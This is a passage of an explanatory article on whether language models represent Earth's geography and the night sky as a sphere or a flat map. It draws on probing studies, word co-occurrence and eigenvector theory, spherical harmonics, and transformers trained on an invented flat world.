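Another approach is to fit a flat map and a globe to the same activations and see which fits better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this with three small models. Their prompts described where three people live and then asked who lives closest to one of them. The researchers recorded the activation x at the last token of that person's city.

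Each candidate shape implies a distance dᵢⱼ between every pair of cities. For each shape, the researchers looked for a matrix W that turns an activation into three numbers, chosen so that the distances between the results match dᵢⱼ as well as possible. They then measured the mismatch, called stress, on cities they had not used for fitting:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The paper tests a flat chart, a cylinder (which joins the chart's east and west edges but still stretches each pole into a circle), a sphere with straight-line distances through it, and a sphere with great-circle distances along its surface. The paper gives −log S, which the table converts back to S, where lower is better.

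| Model | Sphere | Great-circle distances | Flat chart and cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13–0.14 |

The sphere fits best in all three models, and Tiblias and colleagues conclude that it best captures the structure of the representations. But the margins are small, and the scores of different shapes are not really comparable. Great-circle distances were at a disadvantage because straight-line distances can't match them.

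The sphere had an advantage over the flat chart because most pairs of points on a sphere are a fairly similar distance apart, so even a bad arrangement has low stress. If the real places are spread evenly over the Earth, a random arrangement with the best possible scaling has a stress S of about 0.21 on a sphere and about 0.44 on a flat chart. The flat chart improved on its baseline more than the sphere did, so the experiment is consistent with a globe but can't exclude a chart.

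There is also no sign that the models used a globe to answer. Their accuracy was between 49 and 55 percent, about what they would get by choosing at random between the two other people. Tiblias and colleagues found that adding noise to the directions they had found for dates and times of day made the answers less accurate, but they did not repeat the experiment for cities.

### A sphere of stars

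The best evidence for a round map in a language model concerns the night sky. From Earth, the stars appear as points on a sphere. Catalogues list their positions as declination and right ascension, which correspond to latitude and longitude. A model could easily have learned a flat chart from these catalogues.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for the positions of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy and the Pleiades. For each constellation, they used the centre of its area. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about nearness, such as "stargazers spot X right beside", none of which mentions coordinates. Then they recorded the activation at the last token, where the model is about to name a neighbour.

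At every layer, they reduced the 4,700 activations to their top four or eight principal components and fitted a linear regression to the x, y and z coordinates of the objects. To predict an object's position, they fitted the regression on the other 187 objects. They did this for seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. In all but gpt-oss-120b, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees.

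This is much better evidence than Drori's globe because the regression uses so few components. Each predicted coordinate is a sum of at most eight terms and a constant, so the regression can't build a sphere out of dozens of regional signals. Leaving out one object still leaves its neighbours in the data, so the regression that predicts Betelgeuse has been fitted to Rigel and the constellation Orion. But eight components can't hold an independent signal for each of 88 constellations, so the constellations must lie in roughly the same arrangement inside the model as in the sky.

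The sphere also accounts for a large part of the variation. In the early layers it is weak and spread over many components. In later layers it rises into the top eight components, and in many models only the direction that separates stars from constellations accounts for more variation.

#### Ruling out a flat chart

A flat chart and a sphere have much in common, so a good fit to the sphere could be a side effect of a chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested this by working with distances. They averaged each object's activations over the 25 prompts to get a vector vᵢ in the top eight components, and computed Mᵢⱼ = |vᵢ − vⱼ|² for every pair. By Pythagoras' theorem, squared distances add up across perpendicular directions. They could therefore model M as a weighted sum of five matrices, each containing the squared differences in a single coordinate:

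M ≈ (β₁Mₓ + β₂M_y + β₃M_z) + (β₄M_RA + β₅M_Dec)

The first bracket represents the sphere and the second represents the flat chart. RA is right ascension and Dec is declination. Since z is the sine of the declination, the two are almost the same, and the regression can't reliably divide the weight between them. The researchers therefore compared the two shapes without these terms, leaving x and y for the sphere and right ascension for the chart.

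Right ascension wraps from 360 degrees back to 0, so neighboring stars can have very different values. Alpheratz and Scheat, two corners of the Great Square of Pegasus, are about 14 degrees apart in the sky, but their right ascensions differ by 344 degrees. If the models used a flat chart, the two stars' activations would be far apart and β₄ would be positive. Instead, β₄ was zero or negative, while the weights of x and y remained strong.

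This rules out a flat chart in the top eight components, but not in smaller ones. The researchers had reason to look in the top eight, because a direct fit of right ascension and declination mostly pointed to the same components as the sphere. A perfect sphere doesn't fully describe the activations either. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) finds finer patterns in the same activations that also follow positions on the sphere.

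#### Ruling out a map of space

The stars are at very different distances from Earth, so the models could have learned a three-dimensional map of space, which would also give the correct directions. More distant stars would then be further from the centre of the map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not expect the map to be to scale, because the distances in the set span about three orders of magnitude. They tested only the order, by correlating the stars' ranks in distance from Earth with their ranks in distance from the centre, as estimated by the regression.

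The correlations were weak and differed in direction from model to model. Only Llama-3.3's correlation passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did so narrowly. With seven models, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that at least one would pass by luck. Distance was more strongly related to other properties. Constellations were further from the centre than stars, and constellations that people write about often were slightly closer to it than obscure ones.

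#### What the sky experiment leaves open

The sphere appears only with certain prompts. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used sentences such as "X was named after", the R² in the top eight components was close to zero. The signal was still weak in the top 32 components and faded in later layers. They also dropped more varied prompts from an earlier list because prompts about close neighbours scored better, so the published scores come from prompts chosen partly because they scored well.

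This dependence on prompts may arise because the activation at the last token presumably reflects which names the model is likely to produce next. Two objects with the same neighbours would then have similar activations, and a chain of such similarities around the whole sky would form a sphere. The model would be building this round map in response to a question about nearness, rather than using a stored map whenever a prompt mentions a star. The same may be true of places on Earth, where most probes have used bare names or general prompts.

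It is also unclear whether the models use the sphere for anything. When the researchers asked for right ascension and declination directly, the models that reason before answering located most of the stars and other objects to within one degree. The sphere is too rough to be the source of those answers, and gpt-oss-120b, the one model with hardly any sphere, also gives accurate coordinates. The plain prompts might have been unfamiliar to that model, because OpenAI trained it on conversations in a special format, but the sphere was even harder to decode when the researchers used that format. They did not alter any activations, so nobody knows whether moving a star's activation across the sphere would change which neighbour the model names.

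### Questions about distances and routes

The best models can calculate correctly on a sphere, whatever shape their activations have. Some questions in *GPSBench* require a model to calculate the distance or initial direction of travel between two points from their coordinates. One example is a route from Vancouver to a town in southern Nigeria. On a flat map, the town is east and slightly south of Vancouver, at a bearing of about 109 degrees, but the shortest route over the globe starts north-east, at 55 degrees. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, scored 99.9 percent on both distances and directions without tools, which it could not have done by treating the Earth as flat.

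GPT-5.1 scored lower, at 71.4 percent, when asked for points along a great-circle route. These questions can do little to distinguish a flat map from a round one if the route is short or runs mainly north to south. In one example, from eastern China to Java, averaging the endpoints' latitudes and longitudes gives a midpoint only about 43 km from the correct one.

All these questions supply the coordinates, so a model can answer them with a textbook formula and no map. The land-or-water questions in *how does a blind model see the earth* supply them too, but asking them at the poles could test whether a model treats coordinates as positions on a globe. At 90 degrees south, for example, every longitude refers to the same point, so such a model should give the same answer for all of them.

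Questions that give only place names are more revealing, and models do worse on them. *GPSBench* reports that models tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, as if every Canadian city were north of every American one. Portland is actually almost two degrees further north. The models answered correctly when the question included the coordinates.

*MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tests nine models on distances, directions and other spatial relations between places around the world, and finds that they systematically fail on questions that require geospatial reasoning and computation. Letting the models look up facts and use tools improved the results considerably, but letting them reason for longer made little difference. The more likely problem is that the models don't have accurate enough positions for the places, or don't retrieve them when given only a name. If they were instead reasoning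 correctly from a flat Earth, better facts about the places would not help much with long distances.

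## Why does text alone produce a map?

People tend to write about nearby places together, so counts of which place names appear close to each other roughly indicate where the places are. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) used such counts from newspaper articles to map American cities, 14 years before Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2.

Louwerse and Zwaan took 50 large cities and samples of three to five million words each from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. In samples of that size, two cities as close as Memphis and Nashville might never appear in the same paragraph. They therefore used latent semantic analysis, a technique that counts two words as similar if they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear together. They then arranged the cities in two dimensions, with similar cities close together.

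One axis of the sheet correlated with longitude, at 0.61 for the Wall Street Journal and about 0.3 for the other two papers. The other axis correlated with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44. These maps were rougher than those of 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a blank square. The correlations for the students' average positions were above 0.8. The number of times a newspaper mentioned a city correlated more strongly with the city's population, at 0.61 to 0.85.

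Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so the shared word "Tennessee" could have made Memphis and Nashville appear closer together. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names appeared within five words of each other in a collection of a trillion words. The correlations were similar, at 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude.

### From word counts to coordinates

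Karkada and colleagues explain how such counts turn into coordinates inside a model. Raw counts are a poor measure of closeness because "New York" appears near almost everything, so their theory starts from a score that corrects for how common each word is. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a word picked at random from the text is i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that two words picked from nearby positions are i and j. If words fell at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence score measures the excess:

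Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Two words that appear together as often as chance predicts have a score of 0. If they appear together twice as often as that, their score is about 0.67. All scores lie between −2 and 2.

The scores for all pairs of words form a square table, or matrix. Karkada and colleagues used the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, which gives 625 million entries. A word-embedding model such as Word2Vec compresses this table by giving each word a list of d numbers and adjusting the lists until words that appear together have similar lists. This is nearly equivalent to choosing the lists so that the dot product of any two (found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results) is as close as possible to the score for those two words.

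The best choice comes from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word. You can replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's scores as the weights. For most assignments, this changes the numbers' relative sizes, but for an eigenvector it multiplies every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue (λ). The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the pattern in the table. An embedding with d numbers per word approximately consists of the d leading eigenvectors, each scaled by √λ.

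### A square and a globe, worked by hand

In a small enough world, anyone can check that these eigenvectors are coordinates. Suppose each place scores 1 with itself, 0.3 with each neighbour and 0.1 with the place opposite.

Put four towns at the corners of a square. Give the two eastern towns the number +1 and the two western towns −1, which is simply their east–west coordinate. The north-eastern town has one neighbour in the east and one in the west, and the town opposite it is in the west. Its weighted sum is

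1 × (+1) + 0.3 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9.

The other eastern town also gets 0.9, and the western towns get −0.9. Every number is now 0.9 times its original value, so the east–west coordinate is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The north–south coordinate is too, by the same calculation.

Now take six places on a globe: the North Pole, the South Pole and the four equatorial places A, B, C and D from the earlier test of flatness. They are the corners of an octahedron, a solid made of two pyramids joined at the base. Each place has four neighbours, all a quarter of the way round the globe, and one opposite. For the axis that runs through A and C, the coordinate is +1 at A, −1 at C and 0 everywhere else. The weighted sum at A is

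1 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9,

because all four neighbours have the number 0. At B, the contributions of A and C cancel, which leaves 0. This coordinate therefore also has the eigenvalue 0.9, and so do the coordinates along the other two axes.

| Eigenvectors | Square | Octahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Same number everywhere | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Coordinates | 0.9, twice | 0.9, three times |
| Remaining patterns | 0.5, once | 0.5, twice |

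An eigenvector that gives every place the same number gives no information about position, and subtracting the average vector removes it. The leading eigenvectors that remain put the four towns on a flat square and the six places on a sphere. Neither table contains coordinates, and both worlds use the same three scores. The exact scores don't matter much, because in both worlds the eigenvectors that give the coordinates rank ahead of the rest whenever neighbours score higher than opposites.

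Without the poles, A, B, C and D around the equator have the same table of counts as the square of four towns in a field. No algorithm could determine from those counts which arrangement produced them. The counts differ only once the text mentions the poles.

The remaining patterns bend the map. In the square, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 is +1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two, so it lifts one pair and lowers the other, like a saddle. If the embedding includes it, neighbouring towns are 1.18 apart and opposite towns are 1.34 apart, a ratio of 1.13 instead of the 1.41 in a real square. A probe could still recover every town's position perfectly, even though the distances inside the embedding would have the right order but not the right proportions. The full embedding of the octahedron has the same distances.

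### Slow waves

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for places that are evenly spaced in a world without edges. They assume that the score of two words depends only on how far apart the things they refer to are. The simplest case is a ring, such as the months of the year. If x is a month's position on the ring, running from −1 to 1, its embedding is proportional to

(√λ₁ cos πx, √λ₁ sin πx, √λ₂ cos 2πx, √λ₂ sin 2πx, …).

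The waves that complete one cycle a year place the months on a circle, and the waves that complete two bend the circle into a saddle. In Wikipedia, the scores for pairs of months fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If they fall off as exp(−distance/σ), the eigenvalue λₙ is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), so slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and dominate the leading components.

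The proof also covers grids that wrap around in two directions, like the surface of a doughnut, so that anyone who walks off the northern edge comes back at the southern one. The embedding of such a grid consists of waves in both directions.

Real places are unevenly spaced, and most maps have edges. Karkada and colleagues therefore calculated the eigenvectors for the 48 contiguous American states numerically, from a table in which scores depend only on distance. They compared these eigenvectors with the leading components of word embeddings, a text embedding model and activations in Google's Gemma 2 model. All of them rise and fall slowly across the map in similar patterns.

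The researchers judged the match by eye, and they left out Gemma's first component because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. The United States is also too small for the comparison to distinguish a flat world from a round one.

#### Why linear probes work so well

A probe for latitude has to build a steady slope out of waves. Karkada and colleagues calculate how well it can do this with the r leading components of the embedding. On a repeating grid with D dimensions and very many places, the best probe satisfies

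1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2),

where V is 2 for a line and π for a plane. In two dimensions, this guarantees an R² of at least 0.88 with 100 components and 0.94 with 400. To halve the error, a probe needs about four times as many components.

These figures are for a probe fitted to all the places, and a probe can do much worse on places it hasn't seen. When Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 years from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and tested them on other years, the test error peaked at 60 components, where the probe can fit every training year exactly. A penalty on the weights, like the one in ridge regression, removed the peak.

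The calculation also shows that a high score for longitude is weak evidence of a flat map. On a ring, the embedding has no seam, because its waves join up smoothly. A probe can still use those waves to approximate a coordinate that runs from −1 to 1 and jumps where the ends meet. A single sine wave gives an R² of 0.61, and the first ten give 0.94.

### Deleting every link between the months

Word embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without information about how often two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues removed this information by setting Pᵢⱼ equal to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, as if the two appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word for the whole vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings closely matched the deleted scores.

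The information that places the months in a circle came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". The circle still formed when the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

The explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year t, which affects many words at once. Suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ and less common away from it:

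P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is a curve that peaks at zero. If two words have no other connection, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. It depends only on the time between their peaks, so the assumption about distance follows from the hidden variable. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change in a large vocabulary.

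Compression is essential here. An embedding with as many numbers per word as the vocabulary has words can store the deleted entries as zeros. With only 1,000 numbers per word, the most efficient way to store everything else about the year also puts January next to February.

Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to geography, although they didn't repeat the deletion with place names. Some words could indicate location as "ski" and "beach" indicate season. Barenholtz found that the fixed vectors of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to those of place names further east, while words tied to American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", were closer to the names of western places. None of these words gives a place's coordinates, but the correlations with longitude or latitude reached 0.45. If geography works like the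 calendar, a model could put two towns the right distance apart even if no sentence in its training text mentions both.

### The waves of a sphere

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from rings and grids to any world with enough symmetry. For example, the extended theory correctly arranges the 24 major and minor chords from Bach's chorales in the circle of fifths. On a sphere, the theory applies when the score of two words depends only on the angle between the points they refer to. The eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine and cosine waves.

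Spherical harmonics come in degrees. The three of degree 1 are each highest at one point and lowest at the opposite point, and they are the coordinates x, y and z. There are five of degree 2, including one that is high at both poles and low around the equator, and seven of degree 3. In general there are 2ℓ + 1 harmonics of degree ℓ. They all have the same eigenvalue, apart from a constant factor:

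λ_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, from t = −1 to t = 1.

C(t) is the score of two points separated by an angle with cosine t, and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial of degree ℓ. For the octahedron, for example, the three eigenvalues of 0.9 belong to the harmonics of degree 1, and the two eigenvalues of 0.5 belong to harmonics of degree 2. The other three harmonics of degree 2 are zero at all six places, so they can't be detected from those places.

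These blocks of 3, 5 and 7 could be used to test a world's shape, because a flat map has different patterns. Storan and colleagues looked for them in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had published for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In five of the seven models, the leading components were mostly of degree 1, followed by degree 2 and in some cases degree 3. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b showed no clear order.

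The components do not separate cleanly into blocks. In all five models, at least four components were mostly of degree 1, where the theory predicts three. Storan and colleagues attribute this to mixing between the direction that separates stars from constellations and the other directions. The angle between two objects also accounts for only 40 to 58 percent of the variation in how similar their activations are, so much of what these models represent about stars is unrelated to their positions.

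To compare individual objects, the researchers rotated the predicted pattern to fit the activations of Mistral Large 2 and measured the cosine of the angle between each object's predicted and actual vectors. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match. For degree 1, the average cosine was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects' positions. For degree 2, it was 0.73, compared with 0.17 when shuffled.

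### Four old stargazing guides

If the theory is right, the sphere should be present in text about the sky as well as in the language models trained on it. Storan and colleagues searched for it in 24 out-of-copyright astronomy books. Many are organised around mythology, telescopes or a few famous constellations, but some lead the reader across the sky from one object to the next. They kept the four books in which co-occurrence scores correlated significantly with cos θ. These date from 1866 to 1912 and include Garrett Serviss's *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass*. Together they contain only 131,000 tokens, and 39 objects appear often enough to use.

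The three leading components of the guides' co-occurrence table matched the degree-1 harmonics with an average cosine of 0.55. Shuffled positions averaged 0.22 and exceeded 0.32 only 5 percent of the time. The guides therefore do encode a sphere, but imprecisely. The median cosine of 0.68 corresponds to an error of 47 degrees, compared with 14 degrees for Mistral Large 2.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose books whose scores correlate with cos θ. The degree-1 polynomial in the formula is t, the cosine of the angle, so this comes close to choosing books with strong degree-1 harmonics. The selection favoured degree 2 less directly, and the fit there was 0.39, only just above the 0.35 that shuffled positions exceed 5 percent of the time. But the selection can't explain everything, because about one of the 24 books should pass a 5 percent threshold by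 chance, and four did, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less.

The blur may come from the small amount of text. Storan and colleagues simulated books in which co-occurrence depends only on the angle, using the curve they had fitted to the guides. Most simulated books of the same length as the guides gave a cosine below 0.55. Reaching 0.92 took 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly four to eight million tokens. A large language model could easily have been trained on that much text about stargazing.

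General text did not produce a map. In a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, 130 times the length of the guides, the correlation between the scores and cos θ was 0.01. Most of the sample's 792 mentions of the objects are probably not about the sky, since Algol is also a programming language, Mimosa a plant and Peacock a bird. A shortage of mentions is not the main reason for the failure, because the sample had more than twice as many as any one of the guides.

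This failure matters because language models train mostly on general text. A plain count merges every use of "Algol", so a model must separate the star from the programming language before the sphere can appear. That fits the finding that the sphere appears only with prompts about nearness in the night sky.

### Is it still a sphere?

Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that the representation of the sky is a sphere. Storan and colleagues conclude that it is "not a sphere" but a set of spherical harmonics, and they are right about its exact shape. If activations followed only x, y and z, they would lie on a round sphere in three dimensions. Activations that also follow the five harmonics of degree 2 lie on a surface that curves through eight dimensions.

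The models still represent a round sky, and the conclusion is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Every spherical harmonic is a function of position on a sphere. Each point in the sky still corresponds to one point on the bent surface, neighbouring points are still neighbours, and there is no edge or seam. The surface is still a sphere in the same sense that the months still form a closed ring when that ring is bent into a saddle.

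In the ideal case, the squared distance between two objects' vectors is 2(C(1) − C(cos θ)), which depends only on the angle θ between the objects, not on their location or the direction from one to the other. No latitude–longitude chart has this property, so the harmonics are further evidence against a flat chart. However, they also mean that we should not expect internal distances to be proportional to distances on, or through, a round sphere.

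### If word counts give a map, is a map a sign of understanding?

Louwerse and Zwaan made a map without a neural network, which is the basis of a common objection to claims about language models. A commenter on *There is a globe in your LLM*, gabrielrecc, cited their study and suspected that very simple models would produce something like Drori's globe without modelling the world in any deep sense. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that even in people, geographical maps do not strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. The text can also describe a fictional place. *Representing spatial structure through maps and language* (2012) applied word statistics to Middle-earth, the setting of J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, and the resulting locations agreed better with the ones people inferred from text than with the ones they learned from a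 map.

Maps from word counts also have no fixed orientation. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the real United States from a version with north and south reversed. The toy square has the same problem, because turning it upside down leaves every score unchanged. Since its two coordinates have equal eigenvalues, the algorithm could return any rotated pair of axes. A linear probe can predict that Oslo is north of Rome even if the words "north" and "south" played no role inside the model, because the researchers supplied the direction along with the latitudes.

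Barenholtz makes the strongest current version of the objection, by measuring how much of a language model's map overlaps with word statistics. He used a weighted sum to predict Llama-2's activations from fixed word vectors, then subtracted the prediction. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. Barenholtz claims that decoding a property can't establish that a language model has a model of the world, though he doesn't conclude that it lacks one.

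#### The reply

In the same comment thread, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that the argument can support opposite conclusions. If Word2Vec and a language model both contain a map, someone who is sure that Word2Vec has no knowledge of the world will conclude that a map isn't evidence of such knowledge, while someone who thinks a map of the world is knowledge will conclude that Word2Vec has a little. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both people accept the results.

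Another commenter, whestler, argued that a model of reality lets a language model infer things that aren't in its training text, such as the distance between two places that nobody mentions together. The months are an example from a simple system. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every direct link between them, the embedding reconstructed the links from the rest of the vocabulary. "Mere word statistics" is a poor description of a process that can recover a hidden variable like the time of year. But this ability requires only compression, so it does not set large language models apart.

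The objection succeeds against one of the four claims about maps. Any system that compresses enough text about places should end up with decodable positions, so finding them in a language model is not evidence of anything more. The objection doesn't count against the claim that the network uses its map. Nothing used Louwerse and Zwaan's table of city similarities until they turned it into a picture. A language model has further layers that could use the positions to answer a question, and whether they do doesn't depend on how the model learned the positions.

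The theory also weakens one piece of evidence against maps. Barenholtz's probes failed when he left out a whole continent, which seemed to show that the model has no common pair of axes. But apart from a constant, a ridge probe's prediction for a new place is always a weighted sum of that place's dot products with the training places:

prediction = constant + Σⱼ αⱼ (w_new · wⱼ).

If these dot products depend on distance and fall to zero within a few thousand kilometres, a place on a held-out continent has almost no similarity to any training place. The prediction then stays close to the constant, and R² is zero or negative. A network whose map followed the theory perfectly could therefore score as badly on this test as a network with no map.

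### Where language models depart from the theory

The theorems are about word embeddings, which give each word one vector and learn only from pairs of words. Karkada and colleagues offer a reason to expect similar patterns in language models: several studies have found that transformers learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. But a transformer's activations also depend on context. In word embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle of months because it is usually a verb. It starts away from the circle in Gemma 2 too, but if the prompt is "The month of the year is May", it moves towards the circle over successive layers. The theory doesn't describe how this happens.

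Co-occurrence also depends on things other than distance. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the otherwise smooth curve of historical years, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. For places, national borders are probably the main distortion. When Barenholtz fitted probes to GloVe vectors, which are similar to Word2Vec's, the correlation between true and predicted latitude was 0.33 within continents but only 0.06 within countries. If only distance mattered, places within a country should have been in a much better order. The correlation within countries was low partly because he averaged the vectors for the words in each name, but even vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles reached only 0.25. The test with American states could not reveal an effect of national borders, because all the states are in one country.

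Karkada and colleagues also simplify real text by assuming in their main proofs that the score matrix has no negative eigenvalues, when about half are negative for Wikipedia. They show that the same waves appear under a weaker assumption. In practice, the theory predicts the waves' shapes and relative sizes well, but usually not their absolute size.

The slow-wave explanation is weakest on accuracy. It can account for a blurred map of the sky, but not for the star coordinates that several models gave to within one degree. The models may have memorised those coordinates from star catalogues.

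## Does a network trained on an invented world recover that world's shape?

With an invented world, researchers can change the world's shape and test whether a network's map changes too, which they can't do with the Earth. They choose the true positions themselves and can change the world, the training task or the network while holding the other two fixed. They also control the training data, so they can rule out memorised coordinates like those in star catalogues.

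### A flat Earth with real cities

Park placed 5,075 real cities on a flat plane, with x = 10 × longitude and y = 10 × latitude. The distances between them are therefore those of a flat Earth with an edge in the Pacific. Auckland, for example, is about 1,960 units from London and 3,380 units from Honolulu, whereas on the real Earth it is about 18,300 km from London and 7,100 km from Honolulu.

Each city has a random code unrelated to its location. Park generated a million records for each of seven tasks. The networks are six-layer transformers that read these records one character at a time and learn to predict the next character.

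| Task | Sample record | Changes to the map that would leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769 | Shifting, turning or mirroring it |
| Perimeter of a polygon | perimeter(c_4567,c_8901,...)=2856 | Shifting, turning or mirroring it |
| Angle between three cities | angle(c_2345,c_6789,c_123)=97 | The same, and resizing it |
| Area of a triangle | triarea(c_1234,c_5678,c_9012)=45823 | The same as for distance, and stretching it one way while shrinking it the other |
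| Compass direction | compass(c_1234,c_5678)=NE | Shifting or resizing it |
| Whether a city is inside the outline formed by others | inside(c_9012;c_3456,...)=FALSE | All of the above, and any stretching |
| Whether two line segments cross | cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_0123,c_4567)=TRUE | All of the above, and any stretching |

The last column follows from plane geometry, and it shows a limit on what a network can learn from one task. If the map were stretched to twice its width, no answer about what lies inside what, or what crosses what, would change, so a network can't learn the map's proportions from those two kinds of records.

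The records also contain strong evidence that this world is flat. The three angles of any triangle of cities add up to 180 degrees, apart from rounding. On a globe they add up to more. For example, a triangle with corners at the North Pole and at two points a quarter of the way around the equator from each other has three right angles. Park's records combine cities from anywhere on the map, so they contain far more long-range evidence than ordinary text does.

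### Different tasks, different inner shapes

Park first trained a separate network on each task. The network that learned angles began by grouping nearby cities together while its error hardly fell. A map then formed as the error dropped, and the probe's R² rose shortly before the answers became accurate. The arrangement of the cities barely changed after the first 15 percent of training, but the answers kept improving for much longer. Later training presumably improved how the network used the arrangement.

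The shapes of the networks' internal representations differed by task. Besides the strands from distances and the sheet from angles, Park found separate clusters for compass directions, arcs for triangle areas and a diffuse cloud for the inside task. The crossing task was the only one that a network couldn't learn when trained on it alone.

In every network except that one, a linear probe eventually recovered the coordinates with an R² near 1. This was true even for the inside task, whose answers can't determine the map's proportions, because the probe's weights can undo any stretching of the map.

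Some of the internal distances were unrelated to geography. Cities whose codes began with a zero formed separate clusters, probably because numerical answers never begin with a zero and the networks learned to treat a leading zero as the mark of a code. Park excluded these cities from the analysis.

### Networks that learn more tasks agree more

Park measured how similar two networks' arrangements are with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, take the activations for the same cities, subtract their average, and calculate the dot product for every pair of cities. This gives two tables of numbers, K and L, and CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

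CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating or resizing one of the arrangements doesn't change the score, so two networks can score 1 without using the same neurons for the same purpose.

CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance network resembled the others least. After training on two tasks, every pair of networks scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. A third task added little in the later layers, where the average levelled off near 0.85. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starting weights scored 0.89 or more, so networks with no task in common were almost as similar as networks with the same tasks. The crossing task also became learnable when Park combined it with any other task.

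Park presents this as partial support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on diverse data come to represent the world in similar ways, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. One mechanism Huh and colleagues suggest is that each added task reduces the number of representations that are good enough for all the tasks. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel give theoretical support for a related idea by proving that, under certain conditions, agents that solve several classification tasks optimally must represent the underlying factors along roughly perpendicular directions.

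Task variety may not be the only cause of the convergence. All of Park's networks processed 42 million records in total, but each task supplied only a million distinct records, so a two-task network trained on twice as many distinct records as a single-task network. Training a network on two million distinct records of one task would separate the effect of task variety from the effect of having more distinct records.

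Agreement can also depend on the type of network. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that predict the next move of a random walker on a square grid. The walker must return to its starting point in one version, end at either of two points in another, and avoid obstacles in a third. Transformers trained on different versions had nearly the same representation after their first attention step, with a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97 between the well-trained ones, and diverged only in later processing. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a running memory, predicted the moves equally well. A probe could also read the walker's position from them, but the position was mixed with other information rather than represented in a separate stage. Park tested only transformers, whereas the Platonic hypothesis also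 covers networks with different designs.

A high CKA doesn't establish that two networks represent the world as having the same shape. For places spread evenly over the Earth, a perfect globe and a perfect latitude–longitude chart have a CKA of about 0.4. For places distributed like large cities, most of which are far from the chart's seam, a rough calculation gives about 0.8. A CKA of 0.85 is therefore barely higher than one would expect between a flat map and a globe.

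### Adding Atlantis to the map

If a network answers questions from one shared map, it should need to learn a new city's position only once. To test this, Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and invented 100 new cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic around 35° north and 35° west. Park then trained the network further on 100,000 records that mentioned Atlantis, all from one task, mixed with some of the original records so that it wouldn't forget the rest of the world.

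After learning about Atlantis from angles, the network could answer questions about it in the other tasks much better than before, but after learning about it from distances, it could answer only distance questions.

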